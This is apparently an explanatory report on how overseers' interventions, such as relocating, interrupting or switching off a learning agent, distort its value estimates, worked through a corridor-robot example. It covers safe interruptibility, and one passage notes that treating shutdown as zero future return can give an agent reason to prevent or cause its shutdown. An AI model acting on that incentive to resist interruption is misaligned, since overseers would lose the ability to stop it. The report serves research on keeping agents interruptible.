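# Do a learning agent's value estimates survive being moved from outside?

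## What does a learning agent estimate, and what does it mean to move it from outside?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. After each step, it receives a number for how well that step went and adjusts. Many methods rely on estimates of value, which are forecasts of how much reward the agent can still expect from its current situation. The agent learns these estimates from experience, and if people supervise it, that experience includes moments when someone stops it, steers it or picks it up. If the agent mistakes such an intervention for the result of its own action, it learns something false about that action.

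Overseers still have good reasons to intervene. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a research agenda for AI safety with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, has a companion report on AI agents that lists interruptibility among ten principles. Under this principle, human operators should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions safely at any point, and the agent should be unable to tamper with the means of doing so. Reversal matters most here because undoing what an agent did often means putting it back into an earlier state, which it did not reach through any action of its own. The principle is about control and applies whether or not the agent is still learning. If it is, every intervention also becomes part of the data it learns from.

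### A robot in a corridor

Suppose a robot is in a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, with a charging dock just beyond cell 5. The robot's state is the cell it is in. It has two actions in each cell, left and right (left in cell 1 leaves it where it is). Entering the dock gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. Every other step gives a reward of 0.

The robot should prefer an early reward to a late one, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, takes care of that. The next reward counts in full, the one after it counts γ times as much, the one after that γ² times, and so on. The sum is the return:

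$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The value of a state is the return the agent can expect on average from there, given some way of acting. With γ = 0.9 and a robot that always drives right, cell 5 has the value 1, cell 4 has 0.9, cell 3 has 0.81, cell 2 has 0.729 and cell 1 about 0.656. In cells 1 to 4, each value is 0.9 times the value of the cell to the right. In general, the value of a state equals the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. This relation, called the Bellman equation, makes it possible to learn values one step at a time.

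### Four update rules

The most literal way to learn a value is to wait and see. Monte Carlo learning lets the run finish, works out the return G that followed each visit to a state s, and moves the estimate V(s) part of the way toward it:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,G - V(s)\,]$$

The arrow means the right-hand side replaces the old estimate. The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves.

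Temporal-difference learning does not wait. As soon as the robot has gone from s to a next state s′ and received the reward r, it makes the update

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

The term in brackets is the temporal-difference error, which is the reward received plus the discounted estimate of the next state's value, minus the estimate for the state just left. The rewards from the rest of the run are not yet known, so the update uses V(s′) in their place. Using one estimate to correct another is called bootstrapping.

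Suppose that all estimates start at 0, that α is 0.5, and that the robot drives from cell 3 straight to the dock. After one run, Monte Carlo learning has raised the estimates for all three cells, to 0.5 for cell 5, 0.45 for cell 4 and 0.405 for cell 3. Temporal-difference learning has raised only cell 5, because the other two steps led to cells whose estimates were still 0. A second run raises cell 4 to 0.225, and a third raises cell 3 to about 0.10. The dock's effect on the estimates spreads back one cell per run, through the next states the robot recorded. The method therefore depends heavily on s′ being the state the action actually led to.

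A table of state values does not by itself tell the robot what to do. For that it can keep an estimate Q(s, a) for every pair of a state and an action: the return to expect after taking action a in state s. Q-learning updates these action values by

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

where the maximum picks out the action a′ with the highest current estimate in the next state, whether or not the robot goes on to take it. Sarsa (the name spells out state, action, reward, state, action) uses the action that the robot does take next:

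$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

The two rules learn different values when the agent explores, which it must do to find out what its untried actions are worth. In a standard textbook exercise, an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, and a fall gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The agent picks an action at random a tenth of the time. Q-learning learns the values of the shortest route, which runs along the edge, so the agent's random actions sometimes make it fall. Sarsa settles on a longer route away from the edge, because its estimates take those random actions into account. Sarsa is called on-policy because it learns the value of the behaviour the agent follows, while Q-learning is called off-policy because it learns the value of the best behaviour even when the agent follows a different one.

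### What the convergence theorem takes for granted

Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved in *Q-Learning* that Q-learning's estimates converge with probability 1 to the true action values for the best possible behaviour. Recent texts such as *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still give the theorem in nearly the same form.

Q-learning's convergence guarantee requires finitely many states and actions, with a separate table entry for each pair. Rewards must stay within fixed bounds, and the agent must try every action in every state infinitely often. For each pair, the step sizes must add up to infinity while their squares add up to something finite, as with the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, .... The infinite sum lets an estimate recover from any starting value, and the finite sum of squares makes the noise die down. A constant step size α of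 0.5 doesn't qualify, since the estimate would keep jumping with each chance outcome. *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (2021) points out that the step-size condition already implies infinitely many visits to each pair, because steps no larger than 1 can't add up to infinity over finitely many visits.

A fifth condition is that the environment must draw each next state from its own fixed probabilities, which depend only on the current state and action. *Reinforcement Learning* does not list this condition with the others because it is part of the definition of a Markov decision process, the field's standard model of an environment. In the corridor, *right* in cell 4 leads to cell 5 with probability 1. If somebody carries the robot to cell 1 as it takes that action, and the robot records "cell 4, right, reward 0, cell 1", the record contains a step that the corridor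 could never have produced.

Watkins and Dayan's proof shows why this matters. They imagine each step of the agent's past written on a card, with the state, action, reward, next state and step size, and stack the cards into a deck with the newest on top. The deck defines a game. To play an action in some state, the player goes down from the top to the first card that matches both, then tosses a coin whose probability of heads equals that card's step size. On heads, the player collects the card's reward, moves to its next state, and plays the rest of the game with only the cards below it. On tails, the player discards the card and looks for the next match. The initial estimates are at the bottom of the deck, and a player who reaches them takes the one for the current state and action and stops.

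The Q-learning estimates after n steps equal the best achievable scores in this game with n cards. As the deck grows, the odds of the game approach those of the real environment, so the estimates approach the true values. This convergence happens only if the cards are fair samples of the environment, and the card "cell 4, right, cell 1" is not. A single card like this sinks deeper into the deck as new cards are added on top, but a steady supply keeps some near the top.

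Relocation does not always break the theorem. Watkins and Dayan note that the steps need not form a continuous sequence, so a step can begin in a different state from the one where the previous step ended. If the robot completes its move to cell 5, records it, and only then is carried to cell 1, where a new step starts, every card is correct. The harm comes from recording the jump as the result of an action. Relocation may even help with the third condition by bringing the robot to cells it would seldom reach by itself.

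The other complication is that an overseer can behave regularly. If the overseer moves the robot with fixed probabilities that depend only on the robot's state and action, the corridor and the overseer together are in effect a new environment. The cards are then fair samples of that environment and the theorem holds for it, but it no longer leads to the values of the empty corridor. If the overseer's habits drift from week to week, the cards don't come from any fixed environment.

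### Four kinds of intervention

An overseer can do other things besides carry the robot off. Suppose the robot has just chosen *right* in cell 4.

| Intervention | What the overseer does | What the robot records |
|---|---|---|
| Forced action | makes it drive left instead | cell 4, left, reward 0, cell 3 |
| Relocation | carries it to cell 1 | cell 4, right, reward 0, cell 1 |
| Ended episode | switches it off | cell 4, right, reward 0, end of run |
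| Altered reward | lets it drive on, but enters a reward of −1 | cell 4, right, reward −1, cell 5 |

A forced action doesn't change how the environment responds. *Left* in cell 4 still leads to cell 3, so the record is a fair sample whoever chose the action, provided the robot records the action it carried out. If it records *right*, the action it intended, the record is as false as one from a relocation. Forced actions are the best understood of the four. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) gives a general model of them, and the main proofs of safe interruptibility are about forced actions. Safe interruptibility means that repeated interruptions during learning do not change the behaviour the agent finally learns for the uninterrupted task.

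A relocation puts the agent in a state that its own action did not lead to. The overseer may always use the same destination or vary it, and the probabilities with which the agent ends up in each state form the destination distribution, ν. Keeping the agent in place can also be a relocation. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, contrasts overriding an agent's action with forcing it to stay in the same state. Holding the robot in cell 4 while it tries to drive right is a relocation to cell 4, because it would otherwise have moved along the corridor.

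Ending the episode raises a different problem. The update needs an estimate of future reward, and if the robot treats the switch-off as a true end, that estimate is 0. *AI Safety Gridworlds* explains that when shutdown means a return of 0, an agent can get more reward by either preventing the shutdown or causing it, unless its expected future reward is exactly 0. Truncation avoids this by ending a stretch of experience for outside reasons without treating its last state as worth zero.

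Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, study a learner whose rewards are sometimes corrupted. At each step, with a fixed probability below one half, an adversary replaces the reward with a number of any size. The learner still sees the true next state, so what it learns about where actions lead is sound and only the rewards are suspect. When an overseer relocates the learner, what it learns about where actions lead becomes suspect, but the rewards remain sound, at least as long as the overseer doesn't change them.

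It also matters whether and when the learner knows about an intervention. An intervention is announced if the learner is told which steps it affected, and unannounced otherwise. In the corridor, the learner can detect an unannounced relocation from cell 4 to cell 1 because nothing else could move the robot that way. On a slippery floor, where the robot sometimes slides several cells, the learner might mistake the same jump for a slide.

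An overseer can also keep the jump out of the record. In *Enter the Matrix* (2017), pressing a button splits the agent in two. A copy that cannot learn moves away in the real world under a fixed policy, while the learning agent continues in a simulation where it remains on its old cell and keeps collecting reward. When the interruption ends, the program deletes the copy and returns the learner to the real world. The learner doesn't observe the move, so it receives no false next state. In the test, the agent earned a total reward of 9,967, the theoretical maximum. This method requires a simulation good enough to stand in for the world during the interruption.

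A scheduled intervention is one whose time is known in advance. Scheduling differs from announcement, because a robot may know that somebody will move it at some point tonight and still have no mark in its records to show which step was affected. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), leave scheduled interruptions for future work and suspect that they may need a completely different solution. Their example is an agent that the operator interrupts for an hour every night at 2 a.m. The agent should not resist, but it should arrange its current tasks so that the interruption does as little damage as possible.

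### Which value is the right one?

Whether a value estimate should reflect relocations depends on which of two quantities the designer wants. The undisturbed value of a state is the expected discounted reward from there if nobody ever relocates the agent. The disturbed value is the same expectation with relocations counted as part of the environment. A designer who wants the agent to prepare for relocations needs the disturbed value, because an agent can only prepare for an interruption that its estimates take into account.

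Orseau and Armstrong give an example in which a robot would behave differently depending on whether its value estimates include human interruptions. A warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, which is the more important job. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns 0. Ignoring discounting, the correct value of outdoor work is 1 per attempt without interruptions and 0.5 with them.

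Orseau and Armstrong want the first value. They hold that human interventions should count as external to the task, and that the robot should act as if none would ever happen again. This makes sense when the supervision is temporary, or when the designer does not want an overseer's caution to teach the robot to avoid useful work or the overseer. The disturbed value is useful for planning. A manager who knows that the human will keep fetching the robot out of the rain for years needs to plan deliveries around what the robot will actually bring in, which is 0.5.

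The data alone can't determine whether the agent should learn from a relocation or ignore it. In the cliff exercise, a fall also returns the agent to the start, and in the data that jump looks just like a relocation. But nobody wants the agent to ignore the fall, because the cliff is part of the task. The designer has to decide whether the human with the umbrella is part of it too. Reinforcement learning usually treats everything the agent can't change at will as environment, including overseers, so a designer who wants values undisturbed by relocations has to take extra steps.

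### Three senses of survival

For that designer, the estimates can survive in three senses. In the first, the relocations stop, and ordinary experience then brings the estimates back to their undisturbed values. In the second, the relocations never stop, but the estimates still have the same long-run limit. The first does not guarantee the second, since each error may still be fading when the next one occurs.

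The third sense concerns only the ranking of actions. A robot that picks the action with the highest estimate can choose correctly even when its estimates are wrong, as long as the best action in each state still has the highest estimate. In cell 4 the true action values are 0.9 for *right* and 0.729 for *left*, if the robot drives straight to the dock afterwards. Moving both estimates down by 0.1 from these values doesn't change the robot's choice, but moving only the estimate for *right* below 0.729 makes it go left.

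If the estimates still converge to the same values, the robot eventually ranks its options as before, except possibly where values are tied. While an estimate is still recovering, it can lead the robot to choose the wrong action, and the robot then learns from different experiences than it otherwise would have. In the warehouse example, a robot that learns the disturbed values loses the original ranking permanently. Its estimate for outdoor work falls from 1 to 0.5, below the 0.6 for sorting, and if it cannot tell the weather in advance, it stays inside on dry days too.

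## What does a single relocation do to the estimates?

Suppose the robot in the corridor has finished learning. It always drives right, and its estimates for cells 1 to 5 are correct: 0.6561, 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Then somebody carries it to another cell in the middle of a step and never moves it again. The robot receives no signal that it was moved. It keeps using temporal-difference learning with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, and it records the jump as the result of its own action.

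### Two jumps

In the first case the robot drives right in cell 1, and somebody sets it down in cell 5 instead of cell 2. The update is

$$V(1) \leftarrow 0.6561 + 0.5\,[\,0 + 0.9 \times 1 - 0.6561\,] \approx 0.778$$

Cell 1 is the farthest from the dock, yet its estimate is now higher than the 0.729 for cell 2. In the second case the robot drives right in cell 4 and lands in cell 1:

$$V(4) \leftarrow 0.9 + 0.5\,[\,0 + 0.9 \times 0.6561 - 0.9\,] \approx 0.745$$

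This puts cell 4 below cell 3, which has 0.81.

Both times, the update changed only the estimate for the cell the robot left. It used the landing cell's estimate without changing it. The robot's next step starts in the landing cell and is an ordinary one, so the update there is correct. Any damage from the move is therefore in the estimate for the cell where somebody picked the robot up.

Because the estimates were right before the jump, the jump shifts the estimate by αγ times the difference between the value of the cell where the robot landed and the value of the cell it would have reached. That is 0.45 × (1 − 0.729), or about 0.122, for the first jump, and 0.45 × (0.6561 − 1), or about −0.155, for the second. The physical distance doesn't matter, and if the two cells have the same value, the jump introduces no error.

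### How the error fades and spreads

The error from the forward jump shrinks quickly. On its next run, the robot drives from cell 1 to cell 2 as usual, and the update lowers V(1) from 0.778 to 0.717, back below V(2). Each further visit halves the remaining error. The error doesn't spread to other cells, because a robot that always drives right never enters cell 1 from another cell.

The backward jump is messier. The robot is now in cell 1 and has to pass through cells 2 and 3 before it gets back to cell 4, so it uses the wrong V(4) before it can repair it. On the step from cell 3 to cell 4 it makes the update

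$$V(3) \leftarrow 0.81 + 0.5\,[\,0 + 0.9 \times 0.745 - 0.81\,] \approx 0.740$$

V(3) has inherited the error in V(4), multiplied by αγ = 0.45. One step later the robot drives from cell 4 to cell 5, and V(4) recovers to 0.823. If every later run starts in cell 1, the estimates develop like this:

| | V(1) | V(2) | V(3) | V(4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct values | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.810 | 0.900 |
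| Right after the jump | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.810 | 0.745 |
| At the end of that run | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.740 | 0.823 |
| One run later | 0.656 | 0.698 | 0.740 | 0.861 |
| Two runs later | 0.642 | 0.682 | 0.758 | 0.881 |
| Five runs later | 0.621 | 0.700 | 0.797 | 0.898 |
| Nine runs later | 0.643 | 0.723 | 0.809 | 0.900 |

The error travels back through the corridor and gets smaller on the way. The error in V(1) peaks at 0.035 four and five runs after the jump, when V(4) is already within 0.005 of its correct value. V(1) falls because V(2) did, not because the robot once landed in cell 1. The estimates rank the cells correctly from the end of the first run onward, but take much longer to return to their correct values. These results assume the estimates are stored in a table, where an update changes one entry. Updating a neural network would also change the estimates for other states.

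A smaller step size reduces the effect of the jump. With α = 0.1, the forward jump raises V(1) only to 0.680, still below V(2), and the ranking of the cells doesn't change. The ranking reverses only when α is about 0.3 or more. With α = 0.1, the error also shrinks more slowly, because each ordinary visit removes a tenth of it instead of half, so halving it takes seven visits. The error in V(1), summed over all later visits, is 0.2439 for both step sizes, but the smaller α spreads it over more visits, so it is never large enough at any one visit to change the ranking.

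### Traces, whole returns and replay

One-step temporal-difference learning sends an error back one cell at a time. Many learners speed this up with eligibility traces, running records of how recently the agent visited each state. Under the usual rule, given in Cichosz's *Truncating Temporal Differences*, the learner multiplies all traces by γλ at every step, where λ is a number between 0 and 1, and adds 1 to the trace of the current state. It then corrects every state's value estimate by the temporal-difference error times that state's trace. This is the one-step method when λ = 0, and a way of doing Monte Carlo learning during the run instead of after it when λ = 1 (van Hasselt, Madjiheurem and colleagues, 2020, *Expected Eligibility Traces*).

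Traces are useful when the surprise is real. In an example from van Hasselt and colleagues, an agent picks up a key, opens a door with it and finds an unexpected reward. One-step learning credits only the state in which the door opened, while traces also credit the picking up of the key. When the surprise is a relocation, the same mechanism blames every cell on the way. If the robot has driven from cell 1 to cell 4 and then lands back in cell 1, the jump alone changes the estimates as follows:

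| Learner | V(1) | V(2) | V(3) | V(4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step (λ = 0) | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.810 | 0.745 |
| Traces with λ = 0.8 | 0.598 | 0.649 | 0.699 | 0.745 |
| Whole return (λ = 1) | 0.543 | 0.604 | 0.671 | 0.745 |

A higher λ does more total damage to the estimates but better preserves the ranking of the cells. The one-step method puts cell 4 below cell 3, whereas the other two lower the estimates for all four cells and keep them in order. Traces cause a further problem because, unless the learner clears them at the jump, they also carry errors from after the jump back to the cells before it.

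Van Hasselt and colleagues propose expected traces, which also correct states that could have led to the current one, even if the agent did not pass through them this time. In their grid example, the agent first found a reward in the seventh episode. One-step learning updated only the last state, ordinary traces updated that episode's path, and expected traces also updated the paths of earlier episodes that had earned nothing. The effect of a relocation would presumably spread in the same way. If the robot started a run in cell 4 and somebody moved it at once, cells 1 to 3 would lose value too, because earlier runs had passed through them to reach cell 4.

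Under Monte Carlo learning, a jump distorts the return of every cell the robot visited before it, but the errors don't spread afterwards. The update to V(3) never uses V(4), so each clean run halves the error in every cell. Five runs after the backward jump, V(1) is off by less than 0.004 under Monte Carlo learning and by 0.035 under the one-step method, even though the jump initially did more damage to the Monte Carlo estimates. However, this comparison favors Monte Carlo learning because the corridor has no randomness. In a noisy environment, whole returns vary a lot, which is the usual reason for bootstrapping.

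With experience replay, the learner stores its steps and learns from them again later, so a single jump can disturb the estimates more than once. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) describes how DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games, keeps the last million steps and draws 32 of them at random for every 4 new ones. It therefore uses each step eight times on average. In the corridor, each time the robot draws "cell 4, right, reward 0, cell 1" after V(4) has recovered to 0.9, the estimate drops to 0.745 again and the error starts to spread toward cell 1 again. This can happen long after the jump, since according to *A Deeper Look at Experience Replay* (2017), the larger the memory, the later a rare step is likely to affect learning.

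The effect of a false step depends on how many good steps are stored with it. If the memory holds 100 steps from cell 4, one of them false, and the robot learns only from that memory, V(4) averages about 0.897 instead of 0.9. In *Convergence Results For Q-Learning With Experience Replay*, Szlak and Shamir (2021) point out that replay error doesn't average out to zero even when every stored step is genuine, because the learner samples from whatever is in its memory. They prove that Q-learning with replay still converges if fresh experience keeps arriving fast enough, although their bound grows as the learner does more replay per real step. Their proof doesn't cover false steps, but a single false step's share of the memory shrinks toward zero if the memory keeps growing.

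Prioritized replay makes things worse. It draws steps more often if they had larger temporal-difference errors, on the theory that the agent learns more from surprising steps. In a corridor with correct estimates, the relocation is the only surprise. Schaul and colleagues recognise that their method is sensitive to noise spikes, and one of their two variants sets priority by the rank of an error instead of its size, which makes it insensitive to outliers, but the false step would still rank first. With their setting for that variant, the top step in a memory of 100 gets about one draw in ten, compared with one in a hundred under uniform replay. They correct for this by giving frequently drawn steps less weight, but apply the full correction only at the end of training. *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization* (2024) examines a variant that sets priority by the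 expected error in a state. That should help here, since it averages the jump with all the ordinary steps from cell 4.

### Why a bad destination can do more lasting harm

So far the robot has always driven right, whatever its estimates. If it uses them to choose, the direction of the error matters.

After the forward jump, V(1) is 0.778 and V(2) is 0.729. Suppose the robot knows where its actions lead and is greedy, meaning that it always picks the action that looks best. In cell 1 it picks *left*, because driving into the wall keeps it in the cell with the higher value. It gets no reward and lowers V(1) to 0.739. It does the same again, lowers V(1) to 0.702, and then drives right. The overestimate wasted two steps, but it also kept the robot in cell 1, where experience could correct the estimate.

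An underestimate makes the robot avoid that place. In the corridor this can't last, because there is no reward anywhere else, and the estimates for the other cells shrink as the robot wanders among them. But an underestimate can persist when the robot has a decent alternative. Suppose it reaches a fork where action a ends the run with a reward of 1.0 and action b ends it with 0.8, and its estimates Q(a) and Q(b) are correct. As it takes a, somebody moves it to a worthless state before it collects any reward. With α = 0.5, Q(a) falls to 0.5. The robot now prefers b, and because b keeps giving the 0.8 it expects, it never returns to a to find out that a is still worth 1.0.

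The opposite mistake is cheap. If somebody moves the robot to a state worth 2 while it is trying b, Q(b) rises by the same amount, 0.5, to 1.3. The robot takes b, gets 0.8 and lowers the estimate to 1.05. It takes b once more, which lowers the estimate to 0.925, and then returns to a. The four possible cases are:

| Relocation during | To a worthless state | To a state worth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a (truly 1.0) | Q(a) = 0.5; the robot takes b for good | Q(a) = 1.4; it keeps taking a and the error fades |
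| b (truly 0.8) | Q(b) = 0.4; it keeps taking a and the error stays, at no cost | Q(b) = 1.3; it takes b twice and returns to a |

Only one case does lasting harm, and it needs two things: a bad destination, and an action that was the best one until then.

Organisation theorists call this asymmetry the hot stove effect, because someone burned by a hot stove won't touch a cold one either. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, offered it as an alternative to the view that people and organisations avoid risk and resist change because of their character or culture. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, explains that a learner is likely to try an overrated option again and so correct the error, but is unlikely to retry an underrated one.

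The same problem has long been a standard example in the theory of bandits, which are learning problems with a fixed set of options, called arms, and no states. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) describes a greedy learner that tries two arms once each. If the better arm happens to give a reward of 0 and the other gives 1, the learner stays with the worse arm forever. Later work has shown that such failures have a substantial probability even when the learner starts with many samples of each arm. *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (2026) considers any number of arms that either succeed or fail, and proves that once at least one arm has succeeded on its first pull, a purely greedy learner never returns to those that failed. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) constructs a case in which the early data fit a wrong theory of the rewards, and the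 learner then settles on an arm whose rewards keep matching that theory. The robot at the fork is in the same position, but a relocation can cause this even when nothing is random, whereas the bandit learners got there through bad luck in a random environment.

Exploration lets the agent correct an underrated action. An ε-greedy agent picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise picks the one with the highest estimate. With ε = 0.1, the robot at the fork tries the underrated a once in 20 choices on average. Two tries raise Q(a) from 0.5 to 0.75 and then to 0.875, which is above Q(b), so the robot recovers after 40 choices on average, compared with about two for the overrated b.

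A softmax rule, which makes an action more likely the higher its estimate, does somewhat better. *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias* uses this rule in a standard learning model with a constant step size, and that model is still prone to the hot stove effect. If the parameter that controls how strongly choices depend on the estimates is 10, the robot first retries a after about 21 choices on average. It tries a again fewer than three choices later, on average, because the gap between the estimates has narrowed.

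A learner that samples an option less after poor results, without avoiding it entirely, still underrates it on average. In Denrell's example, payoffs average zero, and a learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average was positive or one more if it was negative. An early average of +1 shrinks to about 0.17 in expectation, while an early average of −1 shrinks only to −0.67. If the payoffs have a standard deviation of 1, the final estimates of many such learners average −0.141, and 58.7% of them are below zero. Denrell proves a similar result for updates that move an estimate by a fixed fraction of the error, as a constant α does. The bias in plain averages disappears as samples accumulate, but it can be significant until then.

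In *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, Haupt and Narayanan (2022) let an ε-greedy agent choose between an action that always gives a reward of 0 and another that gives 1 or −1 with equal probability. The two are equally good on average. If ε shrinks toward zero slowly enough that exploration never ends, the agent still picks the safe action with a probability that approaches 1, because it undersamples the risky action after bad draws. When the risky action is strictly better, the agent's preference for safety is only temporary. So endless exploration restores the correct ranking at the fork, where a is better than b, but this can take a while.

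Haupt and Narayanan also give two corrections. The first gives more weight to rewards from actions the agent was unlikely to choose. The second adds a bonus to each action's estimate that grows with time and shrinks with the number of times the action has been tried. With this bonus, a robot would eventually return to action a without random choices, since the bonus for a neglected action keeps growing.

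In people, the effect seems to depend on the kind of outcome. Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *The road not taken*, had participants draw balls from two identical bags after a learning phase designed to make one bag look better. Participants showed signs of a lasting bias when they were trying to avoid something unpleasant, but not when they were collecting money. That result probably doesn't carry over to the simple learners here, because adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change an ε-greedy agent's choices.

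In Q-learning, underestimates last longer, but overestimates spread more easily to earlier states. The update for an earlier state uses only the highest estimate at the fork. When Q(a) falls from 1.0 to 0.5, that maximum falls only to 0.8, because b is still there. When Q(b) instead rises from 0.8 to 1.3, the maximum rises from 1.0 to 1.3. Both initial errors are 0.5, but the underestimate passes on an error of 0.2 and the overestimate one of 0.3, before discounting. *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning* (2026) accordingly treats errors above and below the true values separately.

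### Why a finite number of relocations is harmless in the limit

Q-learning's convergence theorem holds for any starting estimates, including zero, random or badly wrong ones. After any finite number of relocations, the current estimates can be treated as a new starting point, so they still converge to the correct values, at least if the agent keeps exploring.

After the last relocation, the table contains only finite numbers, whatever the earlier relocations did, so we can treat it as the starting table of a new learner. Every step the agent records from then on is a fair sample of the environment. The remaining step sizes still add up to infinity, because removing finitely many terms from an infinite sum leaves it infinite, and their squares still have a finite sum. If the agent keeps trying every action in every state, all the conditions of the theorem hold, and the estimates converge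 to the undisturbed values with probability 1, regardless of how many relocations there were or where they led. The argument requires a last relocation, so it doesn't cover an overseer who never stops moving the agent.

The purely greedy robot at the fork isn't a counterexample, because it stops trying a and so breaks the condition that the agent must try everything infinitely often. If a learner uses replay, the relocation keeps affecting its estimates while the false step is in memory, so the memory must either drop that step eventually or keep growing until the step's share is negligible.

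With step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, each estimate is a plain average of its targets, so a single false target among N has weight 1/N. If the values of the other cells stay correct, the backward jump leaves V(4) off by 0.31/N after N visits, whether the jump came early or late. The error shrinks from 0.031 after ten visits to 0.0003 after a thousand.

The theorem doesn't specify how long recovery takes, but *Hitting-Time Bounds for Asynchronous Q-Learning* (Peng, 2026) bounds the number of steps that Q-learning with a constant step size needs to get within a given error. The bound has a separate term for the time the initial error takes to wear off. For a broad class of exploring behaviour, that term is roughly the time it takes for the agent's starting state to stop affecting where it is likely to be, divided by how often the rarest combination of state and action occurs. Peng's learner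 starts from a table of zeros, so the result applies to a table damaged by relocations only by analogy. But if recovery is limited by how often the agent tries the rarest action, the hot stove effect slows it further, because the agent rarely tries an action that a relocation has made look bad.

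## What do the estimates converge to if relocations continue?

Suppose the overseer never stops moving the robot. At every step, after the robot acts and collects its reward, the overseer moves it with probability p to a state drawn from the destination distribution ν. Otherwise the environment determines the next state as usual. As before, nobody tells the robot about the moves.

### The changed task

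Write P(s′ | s, a) for the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ when nobody interferes. The robot's records then show s′ as the next state with probability

$$P_d(s' \mid s,a) = (1-p)\,P(s' \mid s,a) + p\,\nu(s')$$

If p and ν stay fixed, Q-learning's convergence theorem applies to this changed task under the same conditions as for the original, so the estimates converge to the disturbed values.

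Sarsa and temporal-difference learning also converge to disturbed values, but those of the behaviour the agent follows. Q-learning's off-policy update doesn't protect its estimates from the relocations. The update doesn't depend on which action the agent takes next, but it still takes the maximum over the actions in the state where the overseer put the robot down.

More experience doesn't help either, because with p = 0.2 the records contain on average one relocation for every four ordinary steps, no matter how long the records are.

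### Relocations that are equally likely everywhere

In the simplest case, p and ν are the same for all states and actions, and the relocations don't affect the rewards. The disturbed values then have a simple form, which follows from the Bellman equation. For a fixed way of acting, with r(s) as the expected reward for a step from s, the equation is

$$V_d(s) = r(s) + \gamma(1-p)\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\,V_d(s') + \gamma p \sum_{s'} \nu(s')\,V_d(s')$$

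The last term doesn't depend on s. Wherever the robot is, the prospect of a relocation contributes the same number, which we can call c. So this is also the Bellman equation of a task without relocations, in which the discount factor is γ(1−p) instead of γ and every step pays an extra reward of c. Receiving c at every step forever is worth c/(1−γ(1−p)), whatever the agent does. Solving for c gives

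$$V_d(s) = V_{\gamma(1-p)}(s) + K, \qquad K = \frac{\gamma p}{1-\gamma}\,\bar V$$

where V with the subscript γ(1−p) is the undisturbed value under the lower discount factor, and V̄ is the average of that value over the destinations.

The derivation assumes that the task never ends, so in the corridor the robot now starts again in cell 1 after each visit to the dock. It always drives right. With γ = 0.9 and p = 0.2, the lower discount factor is 0.72.

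| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relocations, γ = 0.9 | 1.602 | 1.780 | 1.978 | 2.198 | 2.442 |
| No relocations, γ = 0.72 | 0.333 | 0.463 | 0.643 | 0.893 | 1.240 |
| Relocations to cell 1, γ = 0.9 | 0.933 | 1.063 | 1.243 | 1.493 | 1.840 |
| Relocations to cell 5, γ = 0.9 | 2.565 | 2.695 | 2.875 | 3.125 | 3.472 |

If the overseer always carries the robot back to cell 1, every cell is worth 0.600 more than in the second row. If the overseer always carries it forward to cell 5, every cell is worth 2.232 more. The destination greatly affects the level of the estimates but doesn't change the differences between them.

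Since agents choose by those differences, the destination can't affect what the agent ends up doing. Rathnam, Murphy and Doshi-Velez proved this for the case where all destinations are equally likely, in *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues extended the proof to any destination distribution that is the same for all states and actions, in *Rethinking Discount Regularization* (2024). The best behaviour in the changed task is the best behaviour in the original task with discount factor γ(1−p). Both papers are about planning from limited data and don't mention overseers, so the application to relocations and the figures in the table are this report's own.

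The agent becomes short-sighted. Suppose it can take a reward of 1 now or a reward of 1.5 three steps later, with no further reward after either until somebody moves the agent. With γ = 0.9, the later reward is worth 0.9³ × 1.5, or about 1.09, so the agent should wait. With p = 0.2, the later reward is worth only 0.72³ × 1.5, or about 0.56, so the agent takes the immediate reward. It makes this switch once p exceeds about 0.03. The constant K adds the same amount to both options, so it doesn't affect the choice.

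This makes sense if relocations will continue, because a robot that somebody may carry off at any moment has less reason to work toward distant rewards. But it is a mistake if relocations happen only during training. Even then, the robot doesn't learn to avoid any particular place because of what the overseer does there, since the overseer does the same thing everywhere.

Some designers deliberately shorten an agent's horizon by lowering its discount factor, because with little data this can stop a planner from relying on noise in its model. Rathnam and colleagues found a drawback in that setting that also applies to relocations. Lowering the discount factor has the same effect on behaviour as adding imaginary steps to the data in proportion to the real steps already there, so it interferes most with the actions the agent knows best. Lowering γ from 0.9 to 0.72 has the effect of adding one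 imaginary step for every four real ones, and relocations with p = 0.2 add steps to the records in the same ratio.

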